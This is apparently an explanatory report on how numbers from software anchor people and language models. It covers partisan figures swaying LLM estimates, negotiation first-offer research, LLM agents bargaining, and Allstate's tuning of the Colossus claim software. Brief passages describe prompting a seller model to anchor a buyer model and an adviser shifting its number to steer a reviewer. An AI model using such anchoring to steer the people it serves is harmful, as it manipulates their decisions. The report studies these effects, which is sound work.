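Unlike a dice roll, a lawyer's demand carries some information, but it also reflects the client's interest. A good model should give the demand some weight and discount it for its source. Jhang's experiment separates the influence of a random number from that of an informative one by giving a model the same number twice, once as the output of a random generator and once as a figure from a reliable source. The difference between the resulting shifts in the model's answers shows how much the source affects them.

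Parties can also use models to produce numbers that favor their side. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) describes simulated price negotiations in which researchers instructed a seller model to anchor the buyer model. In some negotiations, the researchers also warned the buyer model.

A partisan number shifts a model's estimate most when it comes with a description of a method. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company kept. They measured how far each model's estimate moved toward one dissenter on a scale like weight of advice, where 0 is the other sources' average and 1 is the dissenter's figure.

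A dissenter who only stated a figure had almost no influence. One who described a plausible method and gave valid statistics got a weight of 0.58 from GPT-5.4, 0.68 from Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.72 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the statistics were impossible, the weights were still 0.48, 0.67 and 0.64, respectively.

The models could often detect the false statistics when they reviewed the dissenter's message on its own. In one chat, the other sources put customer retention at about 82 percent, while an analyst claimed 49 percent with an implausibly narrow margin of error. Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the margin was suspicious, but still estimated retention at 52 to 55 percent. Telling models to check the statistics did not solve the problem, because the models that gave less weight to false statistics also gave less weight to valid ones.

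These models are at least a generation old, and the tests did not involve legal files. But an expert report commissioned by one side in an injury claim has the same features, including a method, a precise figure and a margin of error. It could shift a model's estimate much further than a bare demand would.

### From the file to the model to the reviewer

Suppose a claimant's lawyer demands $60,000 for a claim that both the insurer's model and the adjuster would otherwise value at $20,000. The demand moves the model's estimate a quarter of the way toward $60,000, so it recommends $30,000. The adjuster has read the demand too, but she is used to lawyers' exaggerations and moves only a tenth of the way, to $24,000. She then sees the model's $30,000, takes it for a neutral second opinion and settles halfway between the two, at $27,000.

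The share of the demand's distance that reaches the final figure is

(1 − w) × d + w × s

where *w* is the weight she gives the model, *d* is the demand's direct pull on her and *s* is its pull on the software. Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.175, or $7,000 of the $40,000 gap.

If the insurer had removed the demand from the model's copy of the file, the model would have recommended $20,000 and she would have settled on $22,000. With no model, she would have stayed at $24,000. The model amplifies the demand's effect in this example only because the demand moves the model more than it moves her. If the demand had moved the model by 5 percent, the model would have recommended $22,000 and she would have ended at $23,000, closer to the original value than the $24,000 she would have chosen alone.

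The adjuster's mistake is to count the demand twice. She discounts it when she reads it under the lawyer's name, but not when the model's number reflects it. If she runs the model again, she will probably get a similar figure, which may look like confirmation even though the same demand influenced both. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, models gave more consistent sentences than retired judges did, but a model can also follow a demand consistently.

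Reading the model's explanation may not help her. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) tested how well models predict the compensation that the European Court of Human Rights awards for harm other than financial loss. The models' legal reasoning often looked plausible when the amounts were wrong. Prompting the models to reason step by step, or giving them similar cases, did not make them reliably better than guessing the median award.

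A company that controls the model can also choose its number to allow for how the reviewer will respond. If an insurer wants the adjuster to settle on $15,000, and knows that she starts at $20,000 and moves halfway toward the number she sees, it should show her $10,000. Liu and Sinchaisri work out this strategy mathematically for an adviser whose client might also consult a personal AI. The adviser shifts its recommendation in the opposite direction from the answer it expects the AI to give, and shifts it most when the client trusts the AI moderately. If she trusts the AI very little, the adviser has nothing to offset, and if she trusts the AI almost completely, offsetting no longer works.

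In their experiment, Liu and Sinchaisri used a simple version of this strategy to try to make forecasts more accurate. They set the enterprise AI's error equal and opposite to the personal AI's. Participants' average error was 24.9 with the adjusted advice and 30.3 without it, but the difference could be due to chance. An adviser with a different goal could use the same method to push people away from the truth.

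A second opinion protects a reviewer only if she asks for it. When participants had to type a four-character code to see the personal AI's advice, they obtained it in 51 percent of rounds. The share fell to 25 percent with a ten-character code, partly because participants ran out of time. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained the advice in a round that required a code.

These experiments test the steps of the chain separately. To test the whole chain, researchers could randomly vary the demand in the model's copy of a file while giving every reviewer the same copy. Varying the demand could then affect the reviewers' answers only through the model.

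### How far the findings carry over to courts and claims offices

In the pathology experiment, the model's number is on the same scale as the expert's answer, just as a recommended prison term or claim value is on the same scale as the judge's or adjuster's decision. The weight of 0.44 also falls within the range that Maryland's faulty worksheets produced in real courts.

But a pathologist who doubts the model can look at the cells again, and researchers can count them afterwards. An adjuster can check whether the software missed a fracture, and a judge can check the weight of a drug. Neither can look up the right payment for a year of pain or the right sentence for possession. The pathologists' apparent ability to discount bad numbers is therefore more likely to carry over to factual errors in a file than to a recommended payment or sentence that is too high or too low.

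The admissions officers had real responsibility, unlike the pathologists and forecasters. But the score they saw did not propose an answer, so it was more like a pretrial risk score than a recommended sentence. The small effect in that study is consistent with the modest effects of risk scores in court, but it is weak evidence that the effect would also be small when software proposes a specific figure, such as $12,000 or nine months.

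The pathologists and forecasters had also judged each case themselves before seeing any advice, so these two experiments may understate how much a recommended number influences a magistrate or adjuster who sees it before judging the case.

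## How do first offers shape negotiated prices, and what changes when software supplies them?

In simulated negotiations, higher opening prices usually lead to higher final prices. It is less certain that making the first offer is an advantage in itself, because that effect nearly vanishes under several corrections for publication bias. Software can now supply an opening price to the buyer, the seller or both, but even an accurate forecast from a model can be a poor opening offer.

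### What the two sides are bargaining over

Suppose Nadia is selling a used car to Tom. A dealer has offered her $17,000, so that is her reservation price, the worst price she would accept. Her target, the price she hopes for, is $21,000. Tom can buy a similar car elsewhere for $20,000, so that is his reservation price, and his target is $16,500. The bargaining range therefore runs from $17,000 to $20,000. Any price inside it leaves both better off than walking away, and at $18,500 each gains $1,500.

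Tom would like to pay just over $17,000, but he doesn't know Nadia's reservation price. If she opens at $21,500, he may use that figure to guess it, as Oesch and Galinsky explain in *First offers in negotiations*. He might conclude that she would refuse anything under $18,500 and start his own bidding there. If they then settle at $19,300, Nadia gains $2,300 and Tom gains $700. Both prefer this price to no deal, so it isn't wrong in the way a forecast can be, but her opening offer has moved $800 from him to her.

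### The first-offer experiments

Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001), in *First offers as anchors*, ran three experiments with simulated sales in which a buyer and a seller bargained only over price. Whichever side made the first offer got the better deal. According to Oesch and Galinsky, first offers explained more than half of the variance in final prices among experienced managers (a correlation above 0.7).

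The advantage of making the first offer disappeared when the recipient focused on information inconsistent with the offer. Recipients thought about the opponent's alternatives to a deal in one experiment, the opponent's reservation price in another, and their own target in the third. Tom could consider Nadia's alternatives by asking what a dealer would pay her.

These groups were too small to show that the first offer had lost all its influence. Orr and Guthrie (2006), in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, list correlations between first offer and outcome of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.34 for groups of 19, 16 and 20, and describe the last group as focusing on its own reservation price, not its target. With groups this small, each correlation is statistically compatible with both zero and 0.6.

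Orr and Guthrie's own meta-analysis combined 19 results from 16 articles, nearly all of them on face-to-face simulated negotiations. The average correlation between the anchor, usually an opening offer, and the outcome was 0.497. They translate this as about fifty cents on the final price for every extra dollar in the opening offer, but a correlation doesn't measure cents on the dollar. The slope does:

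slope = correlation × (spread of final prices / spread of opening offers)

If the standard deviation is $2,000 for opening offers on similar cars and $800 for final prices, a correlation of 0.5 means that each extra dollar in the opening offer goes with a final price that is 20 cents higher on average.

The correlation between the opening number and the outcome was 0.37 among professionals and 0.51 among novices, but Bystranowski and colleagues describe the difference as not statistically significant. Very few of the studies involved professionals. One study of 60 car mechanics and dealers also gave them counterarguments to the anchor, which may have protected them instead of their experience. There is somewhat better evidence that information helps. The correlation was 0.54 when recipients knew little beyond the opening number and 0.38 when they knew something about the opponent's position,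 and the confidence intervals barely overlap.

### Going first and aiming high

*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger meta-analysis, covering 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. It separates the effect of going first from the effect of opening ambitiously. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and its last column shows estimates from the correction methods that detected publication bias and could adjust for it.

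| Effect | Average | Adjusted for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Going first, on one's own share of the deal | 0.42 | −0.13 to 0.32 |
| Ambitious rather than moderate opening, on one's own share | 1.14 | 0.32 to 0.56 |
| Ambitious opening, on the chance of a deal | −0.42 | No adjustment needed |
| Ambitious opening, on the other side's satisfaction | −0.40 | −0.34 |

Only the highest of the four adjusted estimates of the benefit of making the first offer differs clearly from zero. The benefit of making an ambitious first offer is better established, but it applies only to negotiations that end in a deal, and ambitious offers lead to fewer deals. Most studies left failed negotiations out of their results, which makes ambitious offers look more profitable than they are.

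Of the 374 effects, 366 came from written scenarios, laboratory sessions and classroom exercises rather than real bargaining. Field data would also be hard to interpret, because people with better alternatives are more likely to make the first offer, as Oesch and Galinsky note. A seller who opens high and gets a good price may have got it because another buyer was interested.

Petrowsky and colleagues also ran two preregistered experiments with 2,121 Americans. In the simpler one, 1,052 participants played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant who could pay no more than $25 million. Each received an opening offer of $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Higher openings drew higher counteroffers, but they also made buyers expect the talks to fail and think worse of the relationship with the seller.

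The opening offer explained 13 percent of the variation in buyers' first counteroffers and 32 percent in their final ones. The first counteroffers are nevertheless cleaner evidence of anchoring, because the seller was a script that rejected any counteroffer below its opening price and asked for more. A buyer facing an opening price of $21 million could end the exchange by agreeing to pay it, but a buyer facing $36 million could not afford to, and so received the same request after every bid.

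The buyers' questionnaire answers fit poorly with the selective accessibility theory, which predicts that higher opening offers make buyers think more about the plant's good points. Buyers who had seen higher openings reported thinking about those points less. They also saw the seller as more powerful, and this impression accounted for a good part of the effect on their counteroffers. However, buyers answered the questions only after bargaining and may not have known what had influenced them. If perceived power does matter, a valuation program would lack the part of an opponent's influence that comes from the opponent rather than the number.

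### When moving first backfires

A negotiator can lose by going first if she misjudges the other side. If Nadia underestimates the demand for her car and opens at $18,500, she gives up any chance of the $20,000 that Tom would have paid. This risk is greatest for someone who knows little about the market. *When your anchor sinks your boat*, a set of experiments on unequal information, reports that when one side has perfect background information and the other has none, each does better when the other opens. This is probably because the uninformed side can learn what the item is worth from the informed side's offer.

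An opening offer can also reveal preferences that the two sides share. Association for Psychological Science's *When to Make the First Move* describes an experiment in which MBA students with management experience negotiated the sale of a plant, including the transfer date. In some pairs the two sides wanted opposite dates, and in others they wanted the same date without knowing it. *The first-mover disadvantage* (2014), which reports the research, found that going first had its usual benefit when the opening offer covered only issues on which the sides disagreed, but backfired when the offer revealed a shared preference. A buyer who learns that the seller also wants a June transfer can pretend to prefer December and "concede" June in return for a lower price.

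A moderate first offer can also make a settlement less likely. Orr and Guthrie describe an experiment in which students considered a final settlement offer of $12,000 in a dispute over a defective car. They were more likely to accept it if the other side had opened at $2,000 than at $10,000, because the lower opening made $12,000 look generous.

The wording of an opening offer also influences how people respond to it. Nadia can offer her car for $21,500 or request $21,500 for her car, and *Open to offers, but resisting requests* (2020) reports that people resist requests more. An assistant that drafts her message makes this choice for her, perhaps without her noticing.

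Columbia Business School's *Surprising secret behind negotiating win* lists three things a negotiator should know before making a first offer: what the market would pay for the item, what the other side would pay, and what it is worth to her. A pricing model trained on past sales can estimate the first, but it lacks information about a particular buyer's circumstances, such as that his car broke down this morning and he needs another by Monday.

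### Why $19,850 can pull harder than $20,000

People tend to make counteroffers closer to a precise opening price than to a round one. *€14,875?!* (2013) attributes this to plausibility. A seller who asks for $19,850 seems to have worked out the figure, while one who asks for $20,000 seems to be guessing and willing to accept less.

Another explanation builds on the insufficient adjustment theory by adding that the anchor also sets the size of the steps in which people adjust. If the opening price is $20,000, Tom may adjust in steps of $500, and three steps take him to $18,500. If it is $19,850, he may adjust in steps of $50, and three steps take him only to $19,700. His counteroffer is then $1,200 higher, even though the opening price was lower.

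Making a price more exact keeps working on amateurs, but it backfires with experts once the price looks absurdly exact, apparently because they take it as a sign that the seller doesn't know the trade. A used-car dealer who sees $19,853.27, for example, may doubt that anyone could value a ten-year-old car to the cent.

Precise prices can also make people less willing to enter a negotiation, because whoever names one seems inflexible, as Lee, Loschelder and colleagues found in *Too precise to pursue*. Extreme prices also deter people, but by offending them. Most laboratory studies of precision would miss this effect, since their participants have already agreed to negotiate. On an online marketplace, where a buyer can scroll past, it could outweigh the benefit of precision.

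Software produces exact figures unless someone tells it to round. If a person prices a car at $19,850, the last digits may reflect some knowledge, such as the price of a new set of tyres, whereas a model's may only be left over from the calculation. If the model's estimates are typically off by $1,500, "$19,850" and "about $20,000" carry practically the same information, but the exact figure is likely to keep an inexperienced buyer closer to the asking price. A seller who copies it into an advertisement unintentionally gets a stronger anchor, fewer enquiries, or both.

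### List prices and automated home valuations

In an experiment that Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale published in 1987, estate agents, who value property for a living, gave higher estimates of a home's market price when the researchers showed them a higher list price. HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* attributes this to selective accessibility, meaning that a high list price draws the agents' attention to the spacious rooms or the new roof and away from the small yard. The plant buyers' answers count somewhat against this explanation.

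Orr and Guthrie point out that a list price normally contains real information about the market, so the shift alone doesn't show that the agents gave it too much weight.

An automated home valuation is a model's estimate of a house's sale price, based on past sales and the property's features. A list price plainly comes from the seller, whereas a valuation on a website seems impartial, and both buyer and seller can read it before they meet.

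A number that both sides see can move the whole bargaining range. Suppose a seller would accept $390,000 for her house and a buyer would pay $410,000, and a website then values it at $430,000. If each moves a quarter of the way toward that figure, the seller's minimum rises to $400,000 and the buyer's maximum to $415,000, so the range shrinks from $20,000 to $15,000. When both give the valuation the same partial weight *w*, the new range is (1 − *w*) times the old one, so it narrows but doesn't close. But a seller may believe a high valuation more readily than a buyer does. If she moves three quarters of the way, to $420,000, while he still moves one quarter, her minimum exceeds his maximum and they can't reach a deal.

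The first-offer literature is an uncertain guide to the size of such effects. Petrowsky and colleagues excluded third-party estimates from their meta-analysis, so their averages don't apply to automated valuations. Orr and Guthrie include one study in which negotiators had an independent appraisal as well as the opponent's offer, and the correlation between anchor and outcome was still 0.56. This is weak evidence, from a sample of 17, that having an appraisal doesn't cancel the effect of an opponent's offer.

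A study of insurance professionals offers a closer parallel, because the number came from neither negotiator. Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie asked them for the most they would recommend paying a student who had broken three ribs and an arm in a road accident. The driver's policy covered up to $150,000 in one version and $500,000 in the other, and nobody recommended paying the full amount. The average maximum was $51,111 with the lower limit and $79,352 with the higher one, an anchoring index of only 0.08, and the medians were $50,000 and $60,000. A policy limit has no bearing on how badly the student was hurt, so the shift is hard to defend as a use of information. The index is also much smaller than the 0.36 for the wheel of fortune, and another experiment by the same researchers with insurers found no significant effect.

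An accurate automated valuation will be close to the sale price even if neither side reads it, so comparing the two would not show whether the valuation influenced the price. A model may also use the list price as an input, in which case an estimate that looks independent to the buyer reflects the seller's own opening number. A convincing test needs valuations that changed for a reason unrelated to the house, such as a software update, just as Maryland's copying errors changed the worksheets for reasons unrelated to the crimes.

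### Whose number is it?

Tom has reason to discount Nadia's $21,500, since she gains if he believes it. But he should not ignore it, because it may be evidence of her reservation price. People seem to be bad at this discounting. In bargaining experiments that compared an opponent's figure with a random number, the opponent's figure moved offers at least as much.

A negotiator has a different reason to doubt a number from her own adviser, who has no wish to mislead her but can be mistaken. William Bottom and Paul Paese studied the effect of such errors in a simulated sale of a used truck, which Orr and Guthrie describe. Buyers received a tip that the seller could get $15,000 (optimistic), $17,500 (accurate) or $20,000 (pessimistic) from somebody else. They paid $18,110, $18,742 and $19,733 on average, an anchoring index of 0.32. It makes sense to use such a tip, because it bears directly on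 the lowest price the seller would take, but most buyers relied on one that was wrong. Those who heard $20,000 paid about $1,000 more than those who heard the accurate figure.

A salary suggestion from an AI assistant is a number of this kind, and the assistant may tell a job applicant what the job usually pays when she needs to know how much to ask for. Suppose it correctly reports that people in the job usually earn $90,000, and the employer would go as high as $105,000. If the applicant asks for $90,000, she will almost certainly not get more, so the accurate forecast is too low as an opening demand. Nadia would make the same mistake if she opened at $18,500 because a model had correctly predicted that her car would sell for that.

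Extra information from an adviser can hurt a negotiator. Someone with offers of $95,000, $86,000 and $82,000 has the same bargaining power as someone with only the $95,000 offer, because both would fall back on that offer. Yet *Bargaining zone distortion in negotiations*, which reports five studies, found that people with additional alternatives made lower demands and got worse deals, because the extra numbers lowered their estimate of what the other side would pay. An assistant that lists every comparable offer could have the same effect on its user.

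But advice about targets can help the negotiator. Oesch and Galinsky report that people who focus on their target make more ambitious first offers than people who focus on their reservation price. If an assistant told Nadia to aim for $21,000, that number would also anchor her, but upward. A negotiator may want her own side to anchor her this way, as long as her offers don't become so ambitious that she loses deals.

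Anyone given a seemingly neutral number needs to know who produced it and what they gain from it. A marketplace that earns a fee on each completed sale has a reason to suggest prices that sell quickly. An insurer's offer may come from claim software whose values the insurer has set, so using software doesn't make the offer impartial.

### When both negotiators are AI agents

Yoshiki Takenami and colleagues, in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models bargain with copies of themselves over 161 items from Craigslist advertisements, twice for each item in each condition. They compared ordinary negotiations with ones in which they told the seller to open above its target price, with or without a warning to the buyer. The study scores each side on a utility scale, which can be converted into the share of the gap between the two sides' target prices:

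| Model | Rise in price when the seller opened high | Share of the rise that a warning removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% of the gap | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 24% |
| Llama 3 | 44% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 | 29% | 49% |

In Nadia's sale, where the targets are $4,500 apart, this would earn her about $1,200 to $2,000 more. Warning the buyer helped every model, but each recovered less than half of the loss.

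The results may overstate the effect of anchoring itself. The researchers let the seller choose its opening price, and a model told to open high may also bargain harder afterwards, for instance by conceding more slowly. The rise in price therefore reflects the seller's whole strategy. To isolate the effect of the opening price, researchers would have to script that offer and leave the seller's later instructions unchanged.

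Buyer models that reason at length before answering (o1 and QwQ) lost less to the same seller. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the ten-model comparison from 2026 shows that newer ones can still be anchored.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports a similar pattern in GPT and Gemini models. In one of its simulated markets, the average price was lower when the buyer opened than when the seller did. When buying, smaller models such as GPT-4o mini also followed their offers with lower ones, which human bargainers rarely do. It is as if Tom had offered $18,000, then $17,500, then $17,200. From each lower offer, the seller can infer that the previous number meant little, which weakens the buyer's anchor.

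Suppose Tom's agent reports that it has bought the car for $19,300. The price is below his limit of $20,000, so he approves it. He can't tell from the price whether Nadia's agent opened at $19,500 or $24,000, or what his own agent would have paid after a different opening. Before he signs, he could have his agent repeat the negotiation in simulation against several opening prices, a test that would be harder to run with a human negotiator. If the final price rises by 40 cents for each dollar added to the opening price, he knows that a more aggressive seller could have gotten a higher price from him.

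## What did claim-valuation software do to insurance adjusters' judgment?

An insurer can use claim-valuation software to lower its offers without persuading adjusters that injuries are worth less. Vendors sold the software partly on that promise, and several insurers reported savings. It is hard to tell how much of the savings came from anchoring, because insurers also supervised adjusters closely and sometimes required them to get permission to exceed the software's number.

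The best-documented program is Colossus. *Low Ball* (Romano and Hunter, 2012), a report for the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, states that an Australian insurer commissioned Colossus in 1988 to reduce claim payments. Many large American insurers later used the program, including Allstate, where Mark Romano had been the head office's leading expert on it.

### From an injury to a dollar range

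Colossus values general damages, the compensation for pain and other harm that has no bill or receipt. The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010), which includes the full text of a settlement between Allstate and state regulators, describes how the program works. The adjuster reads the medical records and picks the injuries from about 600 profiles. The program prompts her for details of the treatment, its results and the prognosis. About 10,000 rules turn her answers into severity points, which run from zero to hundreds of thousands for the most serious injuries. A curve then converts the points into a dollar range.

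The adjuster enters the medical bills, lost wages and the claimant's share of blame for the accident. The program doesn't assess these figures. It adds the bills and wages to general damages and reduces the total by the share of blame.

Suppose Elena suffers whiplash and a strained shoulder in a collision. The adjuster enters both injuries, twelve physiotherapy visits and some lasting pain, which together come to 1,600 points. The insurer values each point at $5, though in practice the value of a point can vary with severity. The top of the range for general damages is therefore $8,000. The bottom is $6,400, based on Romano and Hunter's report that the low figure is usually 20 percent below the high one. Elena has $5,000 in bills and lost wages, and the adjuster considers her 10 percent to blame.

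The insurer then lowers the value of a point to $4. This is an example of tuning, in which the insurer sets the dollar values that the software assigns to injuries.

| | $5 per point | $4 per point |
|---|---|---|
| Severity points | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| General damages | $6,400 to $8,000 | $5,120 to $6,400 |
| With bills and lost wages | $11,400 to $13,000 | $10,120 to $11,400 |
| After 10 percent for blame | $10,260 to $11,700 | $9,108 to $10,260 |

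The adjuster has made the same judgments about Elena's injuries, treatment and blame, but the new maximum equals the old minimum. If the adjuster always offers the top of the range, the offer to Elena falls by $1,440. The same happens in every other claim in the region, and an adjuster who doesn't remember the old values has no reason to notice.

How much less Elena receives depends on the adjuster's weight of advice and on the negotiation. If the adjuster would have paid $11,700 without the program and moves 60 percent of the way toward the new maximum, the adjuster pays $10,836. If the adjuster ignores the program, the new tuning costs Elena nothing. In the negotiation, a lower opening offer tends to reduce the final settlement.

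### Where the dollar values come from

When an insurer first buys Colossus, experienced adjusters agree on values for a set of hypothetical claims, and these values determine the initial tuning. The insurer then enters a sample of claims it has already settled to see what the program would have recommended. After that, it uses recent settlements to update the values. Allstate made these updates every 12 to 18 months, separately for 119 regions.

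The main measure in this process is the payment rate, the total the insurer paid on a group of claims divided by the total the program recommended. If adjusters paid $10 million on claims the program valued at $8 million, the payment rate is 1.25 and the recommendations are 20 percent below the payments. An insurer that wants the program to reflect its settlements would raise the program's dollar values until the rate is 1.

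Romano and Hunter allege that insurers could also set the gap deliberately. They quote an Allstate memo stating that the company had tuned Colossus to about 20 percent below its regional offices' average. They also quote testimony from a director at Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), which sold the program, that an insurer could tune it to aim for a saving such as 15 percent.

Later updates may only partly correct a program that starts too low, because they reflect payments that adjusters chose after seeing the program's number. Suppose adjusters would pay $20,000 for a certain kind of claim without the software, and the insurer tunes the software to recommend $16,000. If they move halfway toward that figure, they pay $18,000, which becomes the next recommendation. If they move 90 percent of the way, they pay $16,400, and the next recommendation rises by only $400.

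| Recommendation | Adjusters move halfway | Adjusters move 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| After one update | $18,000 | $16,400 |
| After two updates | $19,000 | $16,760 |
| After three updates | $19,500 | $16,760 |

The right-hand column stops rising because Allstate's 2010 agreement with regulators allowed the company not to retune the program when the payment rate was between 0.98 and 1.02. At a recommendation of $16,760, adjusters who move 90 percent of the way toward it pay $17,084, a rate of 1.019. The program seems to match the market, although it recommends 16 percent less than the adjusters would have paid on their own. So the more closely adjusters follow the recommendation, the less useful their settlements are for checking whether it is right.

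Real claimants and their lawyers push back, which would speed up the correction. But the calculation assumes that adjusters keep believing the claim is worth $20,000, and adjusters who have never valued a claim without the program may have no such figure in mind. As a safeguard, the agreement also required Allstate to review how a region's staff evaluated claims if it left that region's tuning unchanged twice in a row.

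An insurer can also lower the recommendations by leaving expensive settlements out of the sample. Romano and Hunter object in particular to leaving out jury verdicts, which they consider the ultimate measure of what a claim is worth. Some exclusions are reasonable, however. Few claims reach a jury, and those that do may differ from the ones that settle. Under the agreement, Allstate flagged claims that had settled at least 50 percent above or below the program's value, but could remove them only if factors outside the program had significantly influenced the payment.

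### The Allstate investigation

Allstate redesigned its claims process in the mid-1990s because its injury payments were rising faster than inflation and other insurers' payments. It hired the consulting firm McKinsey, which wrote on one slide that if Allstate gained, "others must lose", according to Romano and Hunter. Allstate was separately evaluating Colossus, and began using it in 1995 and 1996.

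Claimants and trial lawyers later accused Allstate of misusing the program to lower settlements. In 2009, regulators from Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York began an examination on behalf of other states. According to the Idaho Department of Insurance's order, the examiners reviewed more than a million pages of documents, interviewed over 40 current and former claims employees, and received data on nearly two million injury claims. They "did not identify institutional issues involving underpayment of claims".

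They did find fault with how Allstate managed the tuning. According to Claims Journal, New York's insurance superintendent said the company had not tuned the program consistently across its regions. Deputy superintendent Steven Nachman told CLM, an association for claims professionals, that regional managers had too much discretion and that some had left out important data such as jury verdicts. ProgramBusiness' *Allstate agrees to pay $10M to states in claims handling settlement* describes the examiners' complaint as "too much subjectivity" in the choice of past claims. The agreement itself is milder and reports no evidence of impropriety in any particular selection or tuning.

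Allstate agreed in 2010 to pay $10 million. None of this went to claimants. The states received it mainly to train their examiners in monitoring claims software, which Nachman called a "black box to regulators" in PropertyCasualty360's *Allstate's Use of Colossus Cleared* (2010). Allstate admitted no wrongdoing, and agreed to these terms until the end of 2015:

- It would notify claimants that adjusters might use Colossus, and that its recommendation was only one factor among many.
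- It would tune the program by a uniform procedure, aiming for a payment rate close to 1 with no more than half of settlements above the recommended value.
- Its internal auditors would check the tuning, the accuracy of the data that adjusters entered and the work of the staff who reviewed claims.
- It would not require staff to settle claims "based solely on" the program's value.
- It would not reward staff for settling above or below that value.

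The text of the ban on rewards prohibits rewarding adjusters for settling "above or below" the program's value. Read literally, this stops an insurer from paying adjusters to settle below that value but not from paying them to match it, which is the incentive most likely to discourage independent judgment. Claims Journal instead describes a ban on incentives to settle "at or near" the value, and ProgramBusiness's description is much the same.

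### Why the two sides still disagree

The examiners had planned to review individual claim files, but decided after analysing the data that they didn't need to. This limits what can be concluded from "no systemic underpayment", because payments can closely match the program's values even when both are too low. If the program undervalued whiplash by 20 percent and adjusters followed it, payments would still closely match its recommendations. To find such an error, someone would have to value a sample of claims without seeing the program's number.

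The examiners' data were also limited because, for most years, they covered only claims on which Allstate had used Colossus. The 2008 data included other claims, but Allstate used the program on only about half of its car injury claims, and those may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their value.

Romano, who had been responsible for tuning the program at Allstate, has called the examination incomplete. He told Yerak that the examiners never contacted him (*Former Allstate claims manager offers insight into computerized auto injury payouts*, Chicago Tribune, 2013). He also said that some of what the company had directed him to do was improper and hurt claimants. Romano had sued Allstate over medical leave, and he says the case ended in a nominal settlement. He denied that this dispute explained his criticism. Allstate replied that its claims handling complied with state laws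 and helped give customers fair and timely payments.

In *Low Ball*, Romano and Hunter argue that the new tuning procedure changed nothing of substance and that the ban on incentives did not cover the adjusters' superiors, many of whom could earn bonuses. They also wanted claimants to receive the program's full report, so that claimants could check which injuries and bills the adjuster had entered. Elena, for example, could learn from the report that the adjuster had considered her 10 percent to blame, whereas a notice that a company may use Colossus gives her nothing specific to challenge.

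The vendor defends the program by saying it makes valuations more consistent. A CSC vice president told CLM that it reduced subjectivity, and the regulators agreed that claims software could make the process more objective and efficient. This is a benefit, since two people with the same injury shouldn't receive very different payments because they had different adjusters. But valuations can be consistent and still too low. Documents from *Hensley v. Computer Sciences Corporation*, a class action settled in 2009, also suggest that consistency wasn't the main attraction. CSC's sales material advertised average savings of 19.8 percent. In a 2005 internal email, someone at CSC doubted that clients had spent millions of dollars "just to get consistent".

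Savings alone do not prove underpayment, because adjusters may have been paying too much before. Comparing actual payments with valuations by people who had not seen the software's figures could settle the question, but neither the regulators nor the Consumer Federation published such a comparison.

### Did the number anchor the adjusters?

The examination found that Allstate settled over 90 percent of its Colossus claims within the recommended range. This is weaker evidence of anchoring on the software than it appears, because a person set the range. After the adjuster had evaluated a claim, an evaluation consultant, who was an experienced employee, reviewed the file with the adjuster and set a range for negotiation. The consultant considered the program's value but could depart from it.

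The 90 percent figure therefore shows that adjusters kept to the consultant's range, as their job required. It doesn't show how close that range was to the program's value, or what the consultant would have chosen without seeing that value. The agreement doesn't mention any estimate he made before seeing the program's value.

The Allstate memo about tuning the program 20 percent lower is better evidence. Adjusters could pay more than the program's maximum if the amount was within their authority, but according to the memo they and the consultants usually wanted to "stay within the Colossus range or below". The range may have anchored them. However, under the same memo, managers were to run reports comparing each adjuster's average settlement with the program's range, and some adjusters may have kept to the range because they knew their manager would see those reports.

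Notes from other insurers, which came out in the Hensley case and are reproduced by Romano and Hunter, show how much the rules varied. Motorist Mutual let adjusters settle above the program's maximum only with a supervisor's approval. Ohio Casualty took what people in the industry called the "hammer" approach, under which adjusters had to use the program and stay within its range unless a manager waived the requirement. St. Paul left the decision to the adjuster but could track whether she complied.

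| Possible influence | Evidence in the records | What would help isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Allstate staff preferred to stay within the range although they could exceed it | Settlements before and after a change in tuning, where no rule or bonus depends on the number |
| Supervision | Motorist Mutual required approval to go above the range | Offices with and without the approval rule |
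| Pay | Ohio Casualty tied "Colossus goals" to compensation | Settlements before and after a change in the bonus |
| Control of the inputs | Adjusters changed their answers to get a higher value | A log of every calculation, including abandoned ones |

The evidence on pay is limited. The note about Ohio Casualty is brief and also mentions errors, so the goals may have concerned accurate data entry, not settlement amounts. Romano says that his salary at Allstate's head office depended partly on the size of claim payments, and that the same may be true of some other claims staff there. Such pay would give staff a reason to want low settlements whether or not the software's number influenced anyone.

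If anchoring were the software's main influence, insurers that left the decision to the adjuster should have saved nearly as much as those that pressed adjusters to follow its valuations. The notes are too incomplete to test this. Ohio Casualty reported savings of 30 percent when adjusters used the program correctly, and Motorist Mutual reported substantial savings, but the note on St. Paul includes no figure.

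### When the adjuster controls the number

An adjuster using Colossus interprets the medical records on which the program bases its value, so she can affect that value before it influences her judgment. By contrast, a judge who enters the weight of a drug into a sentencing program has little room to change the recommended term.

This can lower a payment. Romano and Hunter allege that some insurers encouraged adjusters to record an injury as resolved when the medical records suggested that the patient would need more treatment. If this cut Elena's claim from 1,600 points to 1,200, the maximum for her general damages would fall from $8,000 to $6,000 with no change in tuning. Romano and Hunter also describe adjusters trained to look for details in a scan report that would let them enter a slipped disc as a less serious injury. Here the judgment goes wrong before the program produces a number,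 so anchoring can't be the cause. A reviewer who compares the payment with the program's value will find nothing unusual.

Adjusters also learned to raise the number Colossus produced. A sales paper from Insurance Services Office (ISO), which sold a rival program, describes adjusters who changed their answers until Colossus gave the amount they needed to settle a claim. ISO wrote that many of them called this knowing how to "outsmart Colossus". It attributed the fall in savings, from about 20 percent in trials to between 1 and 7 percent at most companies, to this practice.

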